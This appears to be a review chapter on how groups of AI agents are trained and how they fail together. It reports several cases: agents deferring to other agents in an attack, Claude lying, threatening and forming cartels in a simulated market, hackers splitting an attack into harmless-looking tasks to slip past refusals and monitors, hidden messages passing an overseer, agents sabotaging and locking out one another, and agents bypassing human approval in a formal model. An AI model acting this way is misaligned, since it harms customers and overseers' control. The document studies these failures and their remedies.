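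Each scenario combines a *substrate*, which is the physical environment and its rules, with a *background population* of other agents. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate without limit and by any method, but the agents never meet the background population before the test. Poor results therefore reflect difficulty with unfamiliar agents rather than an unfamiliar environment. In *resident mode*, the agents under test are the majority and a few background agents join them. This can show whether they keep cooperating when, for example, a background agent takes more than its fair share. In *visitor mode*, the background agents are the majority, and the agents under test have to adapt to their conventions without retraining.

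The main score is the average payoff of the agents under test. It excludes the payoffs of the strangers they interact with, called the background population, so an agent can score well by exploiting them. Agapiou and colleagues recommend also checking how the background population fares, particularly before any practical use.

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same design to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents for situations played out in ordinary text, such as merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to join a strike, and friends trying to agree on a pub. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the software around it, such as its memory and planning steps. The organisers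 held back 14 scenarios with new partners for the final test, and made a few of those partners uncooperative to see whether agents would notice.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following a convention each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had done markedly better on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their agents to partners they knew.

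These numbers are weak evidence of what current models can do, since Gemma 2 was small even in 2024. Smith and colleagues also report that the model sometimes produced text irrelevant to the task. The drop from practice to test is more informative, because it is another form of the self-play problem.

### Training with a variety of partners

Training each agent with many different partners helps less than one might expect. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi without success, and later realised that it was bound to fail in the lever game too. No self-play agent in the population chooses the 0.9 lever, however many there are, so an agent that trains with them has no reason to choose it either. On the Overcooked layout described above, fictitious co-play, a well-known population method, scored 35 in self-play and 6 in cross-play.

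Work in 2025 and 2026 has had more success, mostly on a small scale. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate by training with a mixed pool of partners, but the agents were small networks with no language. Piche and colleagues trained language models that kept cooperating when they met new agents trained to exploit them, though only in simple games. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that came within 3 points of much larger models at Hanabi, with some benefit on other tasks. However, it learned from a fixed dataset, not from live partners. The paper leaves further training through self-play and a more thorough study of cross-play to future work.

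While working on its program, the coding agent Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners without being prompted to, and used them to check that the program would work with players unlike itself. Chirra and colleagues found this in the experiment log they required each agent to keep.

### How an orchestrator learns to use subagents

Leading labs have put their effort into a different kind of partner, the subagent. Moonshot's account of Kimi K2.5 is the clearest public description of how such training works. In outline, one round goes as follows:

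1. The training system gives the orchestrator a large task, such as finding the opening hours of every museum in twenty cities.
2. The orchestrator decides whether to split the task. If it does, it creates subagents and writes instructions for each one.
3. The subagents work at the same time, each seeing only its own part, and send back their results.
4. The orchestrator reads the results, creates more subagents if it needs them, and writes the final answer.
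5. The training system scores the attempt and adjusts only the orchestrator's parameters, so that the choices behind good attempts become more likely.

The score adds up the three rewards described earlier, for the final result, for creating subagents and for the subtasks they finish:

R = r(result) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish)

λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights that shrink to zero during training. Moonshot also measures an attempt's length by its longest branch. If three subagents take 4, 6 and 10 steps in parallel, the attempt counts as 10 steps, not 20, so the orchestrator gains by dividing the work evenly.

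Training an orchestrator with subagents from its own developer is close to self-play, since the subagents share its task and do as it asks. This prepares it reasonably well to run a team. But in training it never deals with an agent that works for someone else or has reason to mislead it, so it is poorly prepared to bargain with another firm's agent.

### What different kinds of training may teach

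Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, considers three ways labs might train agents together and the bad habits each might encourage. The evidence for the three varies widely.

The first is fully cooperative training, in which every agent works towards the same result, as in an orchestrator's team. OpenAI believes that training models to serve as subagents was an important reason its agents deferred to other agents in the July 2026 incident. This is plausible because a subagent earns its reward by carrying out another agent's instructions, so a model may learn to treat such messages as orders even when the sender has no authority over it. But this is the company's interpretation of its own models' behaviour, and a proper test would compare otherwise identical models with and without the subagent training.

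Moonshot's method trains only the orchestrator, so it teaches a model to give instructions but never directly rewards it for following them. If OpenAI is right, methods that train both roles in one set of parameters, like the root agent and clones described earlier, would be more likely than Moonshot's to produce deference.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated with copies of itself without permission, and Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way. That would worry him less than if models had picked up the habit from training on difficult tasks in general because it helps them succeed. He also expects limits on message length to push agents towards a shorthand that people can't easily read. Both points are conjecture for now.

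In the second kind of training, several agents share a task and each is rewarded according to how much it seems to have contributed. The risk is that an agent could get more reward by claiming credit for others' work, or by hiding its own progress so that no other agent can build on it. Anderson gives the example of automated research, where every agent can see the changes that the others make to shared code. He cites no case of an agent doing either.

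The third is competitive training, where agents try to do better than their rivals, for instance by making the most money. The evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, it is the only multi-agent evaluation Anderson found in system cards, which are developers' reports on their models' abilities and safety. In the simulation, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to two parts of Claude's training, one specific to business and one meant to help it resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

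This is better evidence than exists for the other two, because the developer changed the training and the behaviour changed with it. It still doesn't separate the effects of the two parts of the training, and results from a simulated business may not hold in a real one. The cartels are the most interesting detail, because they show that an agent under pressure to compete had learned to cooperate with its competitors at the customers' expense. At least one part of the training had a sensible purpose, since an agent that strangers can easily exploit is no use in an open market.

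Developers can't solve this simply by having another model watch for bad behaviour and penalise it. Anderson argues that as long as the behaviour benefits the agent, training will also favour agents that do it less visibly or collude to get past the watcher.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published a month before Anderson's analysis, states that developers don't currently train agents built on language models for strategic dealings with competing or hostile agents. This is too sweeping, since Anthropic has trained a model to resist hostile agents and then had to remove some of that training. The Consensus adds that research on multi-agent systems has made progress against miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but that its techniques "have yet to be translated to frontier AI systems". This second claim fits the public record better. Neither Moonshot's account nor Anderson's reporting on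 OpenAI and Anthropic mentions other-play, opponent shaping or practice with a pool of unfamiliar partners. But the labs disclose little about how they train, so they may already be doing some of this work privately.

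## Why well-behaved agents can form an unsafe group

Developers test most AI agents one at a time, even when they expect customers to use them in groups. Anderson argues that safety often doesn't carry over from the members to the group, in which case individual tests are not enough. Several experiments from 2026 support this argument. The failures have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

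Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, and *conflict* is the same failure among agents whose goals partly differ. Conflict includes any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, so it covers overgrazing a shared pasture as well as war. *Collusion* is cooperation that somebody has good reason not to want, as when rival shops agree on prices.

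To illustrate miscoordination, researchers gave two language models further training on the driving rules of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. Although each model followed its own rules correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

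Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to any of the three failures.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A seller knows more than the buyer about a used car |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections have large effects on the group | One agent's invented contact list misleads the rest of the AI Village |
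| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful behaviour | Claude forms cartels in a simulated vending-machine business |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | Automated trading contributes to the 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others will believe | A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to a deal over territory |
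| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Hackers combine the results of harmless-looking tasks into an attack |
| Multi-agent security | Groups have weaknesses that attackers can exploit | Someone plants instructions for other people's agents on Moltbook |

### Diffusion of responsibility

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on twelve tasks. The teams did more for the client's business goals but kept less closely to the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. This should have been the easiest case, since the agents on each team worked for one principal on one job and had no reason to cheat each other.

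Ten of the tasks were to write a consulting proposal on a problem taken from a US federal enforcement case. One was to advise a regional bank on how to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had once done through discriminatory lending. An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against Claude's principles. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect score, but a 2.27-point gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals blind also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

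The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents given a narrow task, such as a financial projection, did it without considering ethics. Agents with a broader role raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the causes and possible remedies in more detail in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient records were synthetic. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

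No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A program within budget can treat only 14 people, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

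In some runs a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same model and shared a folder, but the coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

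The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's score. Most figures are based on about 30 runs.

| Model | One agent alone | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
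| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

Sonnet 4.6's single agent did only slightly better than its teams, but the teams still had plenty of room to become safer. A safety lead raised their score by 16 points.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager approve each piece of work, then tried the same reviews with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They also told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety and, in another version, to report any concerns to the manager. Shen and colleagues describe one incident in which review failed. A coder working on a news recommender devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had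 written a more balanced version itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document before dividing the work, setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe. The manager also made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file in it.

To find out why this worked, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data from the task, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than one agent working alone, even though each team had nine agents. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than ordinary teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted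 for testing, noticing and fixing.

These three behaviours also accounted for about three-quarters of the safety lead's benefit, but almost none of the document's. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, without making anyone more likely to check the whole program. That would explain why the safety lead and the document worked best together.

The researchers call the underlying problem *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from social psychology, where studies of emergencies found that people are less likely to help when others are present. The coders' behaviour was defensible, because users generally want an agent to stick to its assigned task, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can do harm. But it left no agent responsible for problems with the whole system.

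This explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in scores, but they did not assign whether agents tested or fixed anything. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The results also varied by task. In a second experiment, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. Teams' lists were 12 to 17 points less safe than single agents' lists for four of the models, but 3 points less safe for Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 16% of the average gap. On the consulting tasks, giving authority over the team to an independent ethics lead raised Opus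 4.1's proposals above the single-agent standard.

Better models don't reliably solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found that replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 almost eliminated the gap on the sepsis and consulting tasks, but not on the news recommender. The later study found large gaps on the sepsis task with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a good result on one task is clearly weak evidence about the next model or task. There is also little evidence from models other than Claude. GPT-4.1 showed no clear gap because it scored poorly even alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the team's procedures.

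An agent's habit of staying within its own part of a project can also be useful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but only a small share made it into the game. The rest often failed because they clashed with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by having each agent work on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. Mythos Preview's habit of dividing up the files may be related to its failure to check the whole sepsis program, although nobody has tested this.

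These experiments all involve a single principal, and their best remedy depends on that principal to appoint a safety lead and let it change every agent's work. Agents from different companies could just as easily neglect a problem that no single agent is responsible for, but no company could give its agent authority over the others' work.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

An attacker can deliberately make agents lose sight of the larger purpose of their work, as happened unintentionally in the team experiments. Anderson describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, that was run by the hacking group GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude to break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and passed them to other Claude agents. An agent that would refuse to carry out the whole attack may do one piece of it, and a monitor that examines one agent at a time may also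 miss the attack.

A group may also do more than its members could alone, which single-agent safety tests would miss. Anthropic tested this by asking 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Agents working separately found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens. But within the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. About half of the group's discoveries were outside those parts. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, because agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond.

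### Failing to share what each agent knows

Groups can also fail because their members don't tell one another what they know. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer and each member also has a private fact that helps identify the right one.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example of four agents deciding where to send people in an emergency. The facts all four have make two nearby towns look better than a hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule that town out. The other two agents have facts about a fire and a supply truck that make the tunnel to the second town a bad choice.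 None of the four knows that the others have different information.

Anthropic ran 400 tests of this kind for each of several Claude models. In each test, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

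Li and colleagues found the same weakness in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, so it isn't specific to Claude. On 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best groups, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Human groups had similar trouble. On three of the tasks, people scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3% respectively.

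The agents had little trouble reasoning about the facts once they had them. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7%, but when each agent had to reveal everything it knew in the first round, the score rose to 92.6%. Instructing agents to share all their information was much less effective. Talking for longer didn't help, since accuracy on the three tasks fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than 1 point in groups of seven, though each size was tested on only a handful of tasks.

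A simple procedure solved most of the problem. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. The procedure is a good example of a deployment rule because it changes only how the agents talk to each other.

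These scores show that a group can fail even when every agent wants the right answer, a kind of failure Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They don't show how often real teams would fail, because the researchers chose tasks that no agent was likely to solve from its own facts.

Agents with different principals may also withhold information because it could be valuable, and some may lie. In another test by Anthropic, an agent made decisions using reports from four others, one of which gave false reports at a fixed rate. The agent could detect the liar only by noticing contradictions between reports. As that rate rose, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Making agents more trusting would help them accept new information from other agents, but it would also make them easier to deceive.

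### Similar agents making the same choice

Copies of one model can also cause trouble by making the same choices. In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate working versions of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

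Such coincidences are mostly harmless, but they become serious when agents share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a computer system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million job requests. Asking more often is a sensible way for one agent to get ahead, but it stops working when every agent does the same. This is a case of conflict, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs through.

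When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. In theory, similarity could instead help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma should expect the copy to choose as it does, and should therefore cooperate.

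Of the failures described so far, this one applies most directly to agents with different principals. Many of these agents run on the same few models. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly, since they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude, but it still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

Anderson worries that misbehaviour could be correlated in the same way. If something in a shared environment, such as a popular website, leads one agent to behave badly, it may have the same effect on thousands of others at once. A monitor that runs on the same model might be affected too, so Anderson recommends using a model from a different family for the monitor. There is also some evidence that bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent. One of the OpenAI agents of July 2026 gave "peers doing it"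 as a reason to continue the attack on Hugging Face, though these agents may have been inclined to cheat anyway.

One possible remedy is a forum where agents can agree on common rules, such as how often to request a job. But better communication also makes collusion easier. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel in a pricing game, the sellers began fixing prices almost at once. Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to prevent this. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which, 26% of the time, GPT-4 (a 2023 model) passed another model hidden messages in ordinary-looking text without an equally capable overseer noticing.

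### Conflicting instructions

Sometimes agents obstruct one another because people have given them incompatible jobs. In an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each copy had its own computer, and the program was on a fourth that all of them could control. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

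Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, in some cases by locking the others out of the shared computer or disguising their software as another agent's. No one had told them to compete, and each was trying to follow its instructions.

The models differed greatly in how they ended the dispute. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others or didn't end at all, and dozens were unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview ended within two hours. In other runs, all but one agent gave up. Agents that made peace often removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a person to decide.

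Even a truce could come after serious damage. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and later restored the others' access, which anyone who checked only the final result would have missed. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but was likely to favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. The agents had solved the horizontal problem among themselves, but by making a decision their users might have wanted to make.

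This experiment was closer to a multi-principal deployment than the team experiments were, because the agents' instructions conflicted. But one experimenter wrote all the instructions, and the agents were identical, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other and reach a truce. They also had full control of the same computer, which rival companies would rarely allow. The closest real situation is probably several employees of one organisation sending their agents to work on the same system without telling each other.

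Hammond and colleagues predicted in 2025 that as AI systems became more capable, miscoordination would generally decline but conflict and collusion might get worse. Later results are mixed. Mythos 5's success on the hidden-profile tasks fits the prediction, but the sepsis teams did worse with more capable models. In the programming dispute, one of the most capable models produced the most peaceful results. A model's general ability seems to be a poor predictor of how it will behave in a group.

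Training agents to behave better in one of these situations could also cause problems in another. Anderson points out that developers want an agent to keep to its own task when other agents urge it to join an attack, but to give way when its task brings it into conflict with others. An agent that is simply more determined, or more accommodating, will do well in only one of these cases.

### Accepting correction alone and in a group

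A person can limit the damage from all of these failures by switching off a misbehaving agent, provided the agent allows it. An agent that accepts human correction or shutdown is *corrigible*. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that two agents may each be corrigible alone but not when they act together.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In the game, an agent can take an action immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It wants what the person wants, but it isn't sure how good the action is. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Acting immediately gives an average of 1. Waiting is better if the person approves the action only when it is good, because the result is then 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5.

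Waiting is less attractive if the person makes mistakes. In the model, the person approves an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal and colleagues show that it will wait if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. Above that range it is confident enough to act without approval, and below it the agent switches itself off. If σ² and β are both 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

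Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's is worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so their combined value is 0.4 times the first's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives the result each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

| | **Agent 2 launches** | **Agent 2 waits** | **Agent 2 switches off** |
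|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, because its expected result is 0.49 if it waits and 0.48 if it launches. The same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 is off, so each agent is corrigible alone. But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better to launch as well, because it expects 0.10 if it launches and 0.03 if it waits. The only equilibrium in the table is for both agents to launch, so both bypass the manager and expect a worse result than if both had waited.

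Agent 1 launches because waiting would allow the manager to run only the other campaign, which agent 1 thinks is a bad one. More exactly, if agent 2 is going to launch, agent 1 has to consider how much its own campaign would add:

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

Agent 1 believes that z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. It would wait only if the mean were at most half the variance, or 0.16, so it launches. With the same budget shares, two agents that value their own campaigns at μ and each other's at −μ can both end up launching whenever μ is above 0.3, so the result doesn't depend on 0.48 being close to the limit of 0.5.

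If the combined value of the two actions is their sum, u₁ + u₂, then z is u₁. Agent 2's choice doesn't affect agent 1's, and agents that are corrigible alone remain so together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. But corrigibility can fail if running both actions creates even a small extra benefit. For example, an agent with μ = 0.4 would wait if alone, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises the mean to 0.55, which is over the limit.

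These examples depend on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always knew the true values and chose the best option, neither agent could do better by acting without approval, however much they disagreed. The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. The result is mathematical, and the paper doesn't test whether language models behave this way.

The advertising agents share one overseer. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues considered a case with two principals, rival nations that use AI systems to respond to a threat to undersea cables. The payoffs are invented. If both systems wait for human approval, diplomacy gives each nation 6. If both act immediately, each nation gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, because its nation would then get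 5 from waiting and 4 from acting. But a system that expects the other to act should act too, because its nation then gets 3 instead of 2.

Unlike the advertising agents, these systems have no reason to act if each is confident that the other will wait, so a believable promise would be enough to prevent the bad outcome. The marketing manager can solve the problem more easily by taking away the agents' ability to launch a campaign without approval. Nobody has that authority over both nations, so each government would need some way to check that the other's system was waiting.

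## Evidence from trained agents, changed rules and real markets

Researchers study groups of AI agents in three main ways. They can put agents in a simulated market and see how they come to behave. They can keep the agents the same and change one rule. Or they can compare a real market before and after companies start using such agents.

| Method | Held fixed | Varied | What it can show | Main weakness |
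|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated market** | The market and its rules | The agents' learning method, model or instructions | What the agents do, and what they would do in situations that never came up | The market and the agents may not resemble real ones |
| **Changed rule** | The agents, their goals and the task | One deployment rule | Whether that rule caused a difference | The effect may not carry over to other agents or tasks |
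| **Real market** | Nothing, so researchers have to find fair comparisons | Adoption, which companies decide for themselves | Whether real prices changed | Researchers may not know what software each company uses, or why |

### Learning programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at high prices by themselves. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products, and a separate program sets each firm's price. Both programs choose from a list of 15 prices at the same time, then observe each other's price. They have no other way to communicate. Neither program has built-in information about how demand works or instructions to cooperate.

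Firm 1 sells the quantity

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy neither product. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 from each. But if both firms charge 1.93, either one can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 0.412 for that round, while its rival's profit drops to 0.201. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma with many prices in place of two moves.

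The programs use *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. There is one estimate for each price in each situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 225 situations and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, π is the profit it made, and the last term is the highest estimate in the new situation s′. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If an entry is 5, the profit is 0.3, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6, the new entry is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The programs choose prices at random at first, and do so less and less often over time.

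To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the *profit gain*:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

π̄ is the average profit per firm after the programs settle down, πᴺ is the profit in the single-round equilibrium, and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. A gain of 0 means competitive profits and a gain of 1 means monopoly profits. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the gain was between 70% and 90% throughout. In the version they examined most closely it was 85%, which is a profit of about 0.32 per firm. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

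### What happened after a price cut

High prices can come from collusion, or from programs that learned badly and missed a chance to undercut each other. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for cases where firms keep prices high by punishing any firm that cuts them. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both continue as they had learned.

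The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. When the starting price was 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the original cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the cheating firm's long-run profit by 3–4% on average. Even a short punishment can make a cut unprofitable. In the example above, a firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level gains about 0.07 once, then loses 0.11 in a single round at the competitive price.

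Two other results supported the explanation that the programs were punishing price cuts. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a cut, made only modest gains. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices below that level before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that a system that was only returning to its resting point would not do this.

### Whether the high prices are collusion

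Recent critics accept that the programs reach high prices but doubt that punishment keeps the prices there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then stopped all learning. When they forced one program to cut its price for a round, they saw the same pattern as before, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival also cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51, in 960 of the pairs. Firms trying to keep prices high have little reason to punish a competitor for charging more.

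They also found that in 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point. Prices in these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of a scheme for handling price cuts. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same property in 92% of their sessions, but took it to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation reliably.

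Calvano and colleagues had mainly tested price cuts that last one round. In the most damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated the best possible long-run response to each program's fixed policy. This response raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by departing from what it had learned. This suggests that the programs kept their prices high because they had never found the profitable way to cheat. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium and that the others lost very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures, but say the losses cover only one step at a time. The two studies also trained their programs somewhat differently, which may explain part of the difference in results.

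Other work describes how prices can become high without punishment. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), programs get stuck at whatever prices they have reached when they stop experimenting. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that estimate demand from a faulty model and then choose the best price for that estimate. The sellers' prices come to rise and fall together even though each seller experiments independently. A seller that leaves its rival out of the calculation then loses few customers when it charges more, so it overestimates how much it can charge.

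Customers pay the same high price whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If programs punish price cuts, a regulator could look for that response in the code, but if they don't experiment enough, better learning would bring prices down. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. For now, it is safer to say that these programs learn to charge high prices together than to call them a cartel.

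### Language models as sellers

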